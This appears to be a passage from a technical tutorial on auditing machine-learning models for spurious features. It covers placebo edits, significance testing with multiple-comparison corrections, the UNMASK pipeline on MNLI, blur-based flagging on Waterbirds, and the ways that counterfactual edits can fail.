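As a placebo, the auditor replaces one neutral word in each of the same reviews, for example "film" with "movie". The average change is −0.01. Subtracting the placebo change from the name's change in each review gives an average difference of −0.11. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.32, t is about −4.9 and the p-value is roughly 0.000002. This is well below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, a strict threshold for testing 20 features.

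If a model returns only a class rather than a probability, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which compares how many predictions flip in each direction. If 30 reviews change from positive to negative and 6 the other way, the statistic is (30 − 6)²/(30 + 6) = 16, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

### Placebo edits

A placebo is necessary because a model may react to any change in its input. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. Without this placebo, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence that the model relied on gender.

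The placebo should also change about as much text as the real edit. In one study, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions changed 5–6% of Llama 3.1's answers to two yes-or-no questions, and paraphrasing 60% changed 13–14%. The researchers then used matched paraphrases to retest an earlier finding that gender and writing style affect the medical advice of two Llama models. After correction, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model.

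This comparison can detect real effects, even tiny ones. On Bias in Bios, changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" in Qwen3-32B by about 0.5, which was statistically clear. But the effect was tiny, since these log-odds had a standard deviation of 15–20, and the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the placebo did. An auditor should therefore report an effect's size as well as its significance. A null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because some paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which makes the placebo's effect too large.

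A language model asked to edit one feature of a text may also correct typos or change the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model make the edit and then undo it, and comparing the two rewritten versions with each other. Both versions have corrected typos, so the effect of the correction cancels out. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the feature's own effect without interacting with it.

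Very small score changes must also be computed with enough numerical precision. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, measured how rewriting paragraphs changes the scores of models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Rounding error dominated these changes in a reduced-precision number format, so they had to repeat the scoring in full 32-bit precision.

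### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, used in the worked example, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every feature up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted features. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, Bonferroni accepts one feature and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four.

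The auditor should also test features on different inputs from those used to find them. A word that scored high by chance on some reviews may look influential again when the auditor edits the same reviews. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used separate inputs for the two steps when they looked for attributes that influence language models' decisions on job, loan and university applications. A language model suggested attributes after reading 30 applications per task, and the researchers tested those attributes on up to 2,500. They applied the Bonferroni correction to every attribute that entered testing, including those they dropped early because a significant result had become unlikely.

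### UNMASK

UNMASK, from August 2026, is the most developed version of this procedure, although it has no placebo edit and no expert judgement. Its candidates come from a language model rather than gradients. GPT-4o processed 5,000 MNLI training pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and generated 625 patterns, each as a one-line program. Removing faulty and duplicate programs left 172.

A statistical filter then used 70% of the pairs to test whether each pattern predicts a label, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and repeated the test on the other 30%. A pattern had to raise the odds of its label by at least 50% in both tests. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

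All ten passed step 2, the comparison on pairs with a different label. However, this comparison used training pairs. A model that has fitted the exceptions among those pairs makes few mistakes on them even if it uses a shortcut, so held-out inputs are safer for this step.

For step 3, GPT-4o edited the pairs. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged how the two sentences now related, without seeing the original label. GPT-4o got feedback on rejected edits and tried again. The shift for each pair is

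Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

The paper's formula has the edited pair in both places, a misprint that would make every shift zero. A pattern counted as used if the average shift was below −0.03 and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

| Pattern | Label it supports | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift, points | t, BERT | t, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
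| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | −4.5 | −4.2 |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| "Never", "nothing" etc. in exactly one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
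| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| "There" or "is" first, "no" second | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| "And" or "but" first, "never" or "always" second | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

The test confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, in all three training runs of each model. (The t-values come from one run each. The mean shifts appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.)

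The rejection of the last pattern is weak evidence that the models ignore it. Its average shift was larger than those of two confirmed patterns, but with only 27 edited pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% level, and a smaller chance at the 1% level the researchers required. About 80 pairs would have given an 80% chance at the 5% level.

The researchers do not report correcting for the ten patterns tested in this step. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.005, and one pattern on each model would fail in the runs shown (p-values of 0.0073 and 0.0075). A Benjamini–Hochberg correction would leave the counts at nine and six.

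The missing placebo matters more, because the edited pairs were training examples whose correct label was the one the pattern supports. BERT probably already gave that label a high probability, so almost any rewording could only lower it. Two results suggest that this general reaction to rewording was small. For three patterns, the same edits hardly affected RoBERTa. On film reviews, where the test confirmed none of 13 sentiment patterns, the average shift was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. But reducing word overlap probably takes more rewording than those edits did, so the 11–15 point shifts for overlap most need a placebo.

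Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. The best method trained BERT alongside a small model given only the patterns, so that BERT gained less from learning them, and reweighted the examples. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points. The discovery steps may not have been essential to this gain. With a simpler version of the method, BERT reached 63.8% using UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% using ten words chosen by word-label statistics, although the second figure comes from a single run.

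### What gradients would add and miss

UNMASK chooses its ten patterns before it uses the audited model, so it can easily miss a rare shortcut. In the ActorCorr experiments, GPT-2 learned to rely on two actors' names that appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. A sample of 5,000 reviews would contain about 15 of these, seven or eight per actor, spread over 125 batches. A language model reading one batch at a time would probably miss both names. A list of pooled gradient scores might well include them, if the scores work for that kind of network.

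Signed scores such as IG would also suggest which label a word supports, and so which direction of change to test for. But the auditor shouldn't use gradients to choose which texts to edit, because editing only the reviews in which "Freeman" scores highest would exaggerate the word's average effect.

Gradient scores would miss much of what UNMASK found. Four of the six patterns confirmed on both models could not appear on a list of words, because three concern word overlap and one concerns length. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, a word list compiled from word-label statistics contained only insults, while UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups labelled in the dataset, such as Muslims and Black people. Gradients might have produced a better list than those statistics, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not try them.

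The two sources of candidates are easy to combine, because steps 2 to 6 are the same for both. A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees, most of it for the edits.

### Flagging images without naming a feature

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses one generic edit for every input. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. This takes two runs of the model per image and no group labels. Here are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds:

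| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 70.4% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, and 36.6% of the flagged images were such birds. Kumar then retrained the network so that flagged and unflagged images of each class counted equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

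Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions, and that memorised answers are fragile. A simpler possibility is that blur removes the details of the bird but keeps the colours of the background, so a network that relies on both has only the background left. The network would then change its predictions for birds on unusual backgrounds even if it had memorised nothing. If this is right, the method could fail for a small hospital tag, which blur would erase along with the real evidence. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, since it covers only one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

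The flagged images could still help an auditor think of a feature to test. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, compared with fewer than 2% of the other waterbirds, and an auditor comparing the two groups might well notice the difference. The auditor would then have to swap the backgrounds to confirm the suspicion.

### How edits fail

#### Unnatural inputs

An edit can change the prediction by introducing an artifact. Yang and Wang had a language model delete the paragraphs that reported one result of a scientific paper. One of the researchers read 20 deletions that had passed automatic checks and found six invalid because they left the text incoherent, for example with an empty heading or a wrong count of experiments. As a placebo, the researchers deleted background text of similar length. They note that even this deletion may lower a paper's score for good reason, because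 reviewers care about how well a paper covers earlier work.

For images, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, avoid blank patches by swapping small squares between real pictures. They planted a decoy in the same place in every picture of a given clothing class, then swapped each of the 49 squares of a sneaker picture with the corresponding squares of 50 shirt pictures. The network's certainty dropped most when the square containing the decoy was swapped. But the drop was small when the shirt was bright at that spot, so the result also depends on the replacement square.

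#### Changed meaning

If an edit changes the correct answer, a good model should change its prediction too. A graduate student checked 50 of UNMASK's approved MNLI edits and found that five had changed the relation between the sentences. If 10% of all the edits change the answer, and each rightly lowers the probability by 0.8, they alone shift the average by 8 points, which is as large as several of the confirmed effects. Their actual effect was probably much smaller, because all five were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

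An edit can also preserve the meaning by keeping the feature in another form. In one of UNMASK's examples, the edit removes "no" but adds "cannot", which is not on the rule's list of negation words. The shift then measures reliance on the listed words, not on negation in general.

Some features can't be tested by removing them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that deleting "not" usually changes the right answer, so a changed prediction isn't evidence of a fault. The alternative is to keep the feature and change the rest of the text, as HANS does with word overlap, but the result depends on what else changes. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the high-overlap, non-entailment pairs in HANS and 93.6% of those in MNLI's validation data. HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the low score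 on HANS doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

#### Redundant cues

Removing one of two redundant cues, such as "Morgan" or "Freeman", may not change the prediction. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments that change one thing at a time, whether in the input or inside the network, systematically miss such causes. The remedy is to remove the cues both separately and together. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK removes them together by default, so it can detect this reliance, but each pattern is then credited with the combined effect. For BERT on CivilComments, all ten patterns passed joint removal, but the pattern for interjections failed when removed alone.

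### Judging whether the feature is spurious

Joshi and colleagues suggest considering two probabilities, which someone who knows the task can usually estimate without an experiment. The probability of necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if the feature changes. The probability of sufficiency is how likely adding the feature is to produce the label in a text that has neither. For a director's name in a film review, both are close to zero, so any reliance on the name is a fault. For "not", the probability of necessity is high and the probability of sufficiency is low, so a model should use the word but not treat it as decisive.

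Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the auditor's definition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the view that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on context, with the view that a correlation is spurious only if the word has no direct causal connection to the label. "Superb" would be spurious under the first view but not the second.

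Without this step, a pipeline can list a legitimate feature as spurious. On CivilComments, UNMASK's pipeline listed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious feature, although an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. Removing these terms had the largest effect of any pattern, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. The same list included words for religions and ethnic groups, which a moderator would much more readily call spurious.

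Whether a feature is spurious sometimes depends on the individual case. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the language model QwQ-32B accepted job applicants 4 percentage points more often when their applications showed stronger Spanish. This preference is reasonable if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers but hard to defend otherwise. The researchers use "bias" to mean only a systematic effect on decisions, and leave open whether the effect is appropriate.

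An expert can take a long time to judge a long list of confirmed words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a person labels a small number of words as spurious or genuine, and a second classifier learns to label the rest, including words from other domains. This classifier can repeat the person's mistakes on similar words, so the expert should still check any word that would lead to a change in the model.
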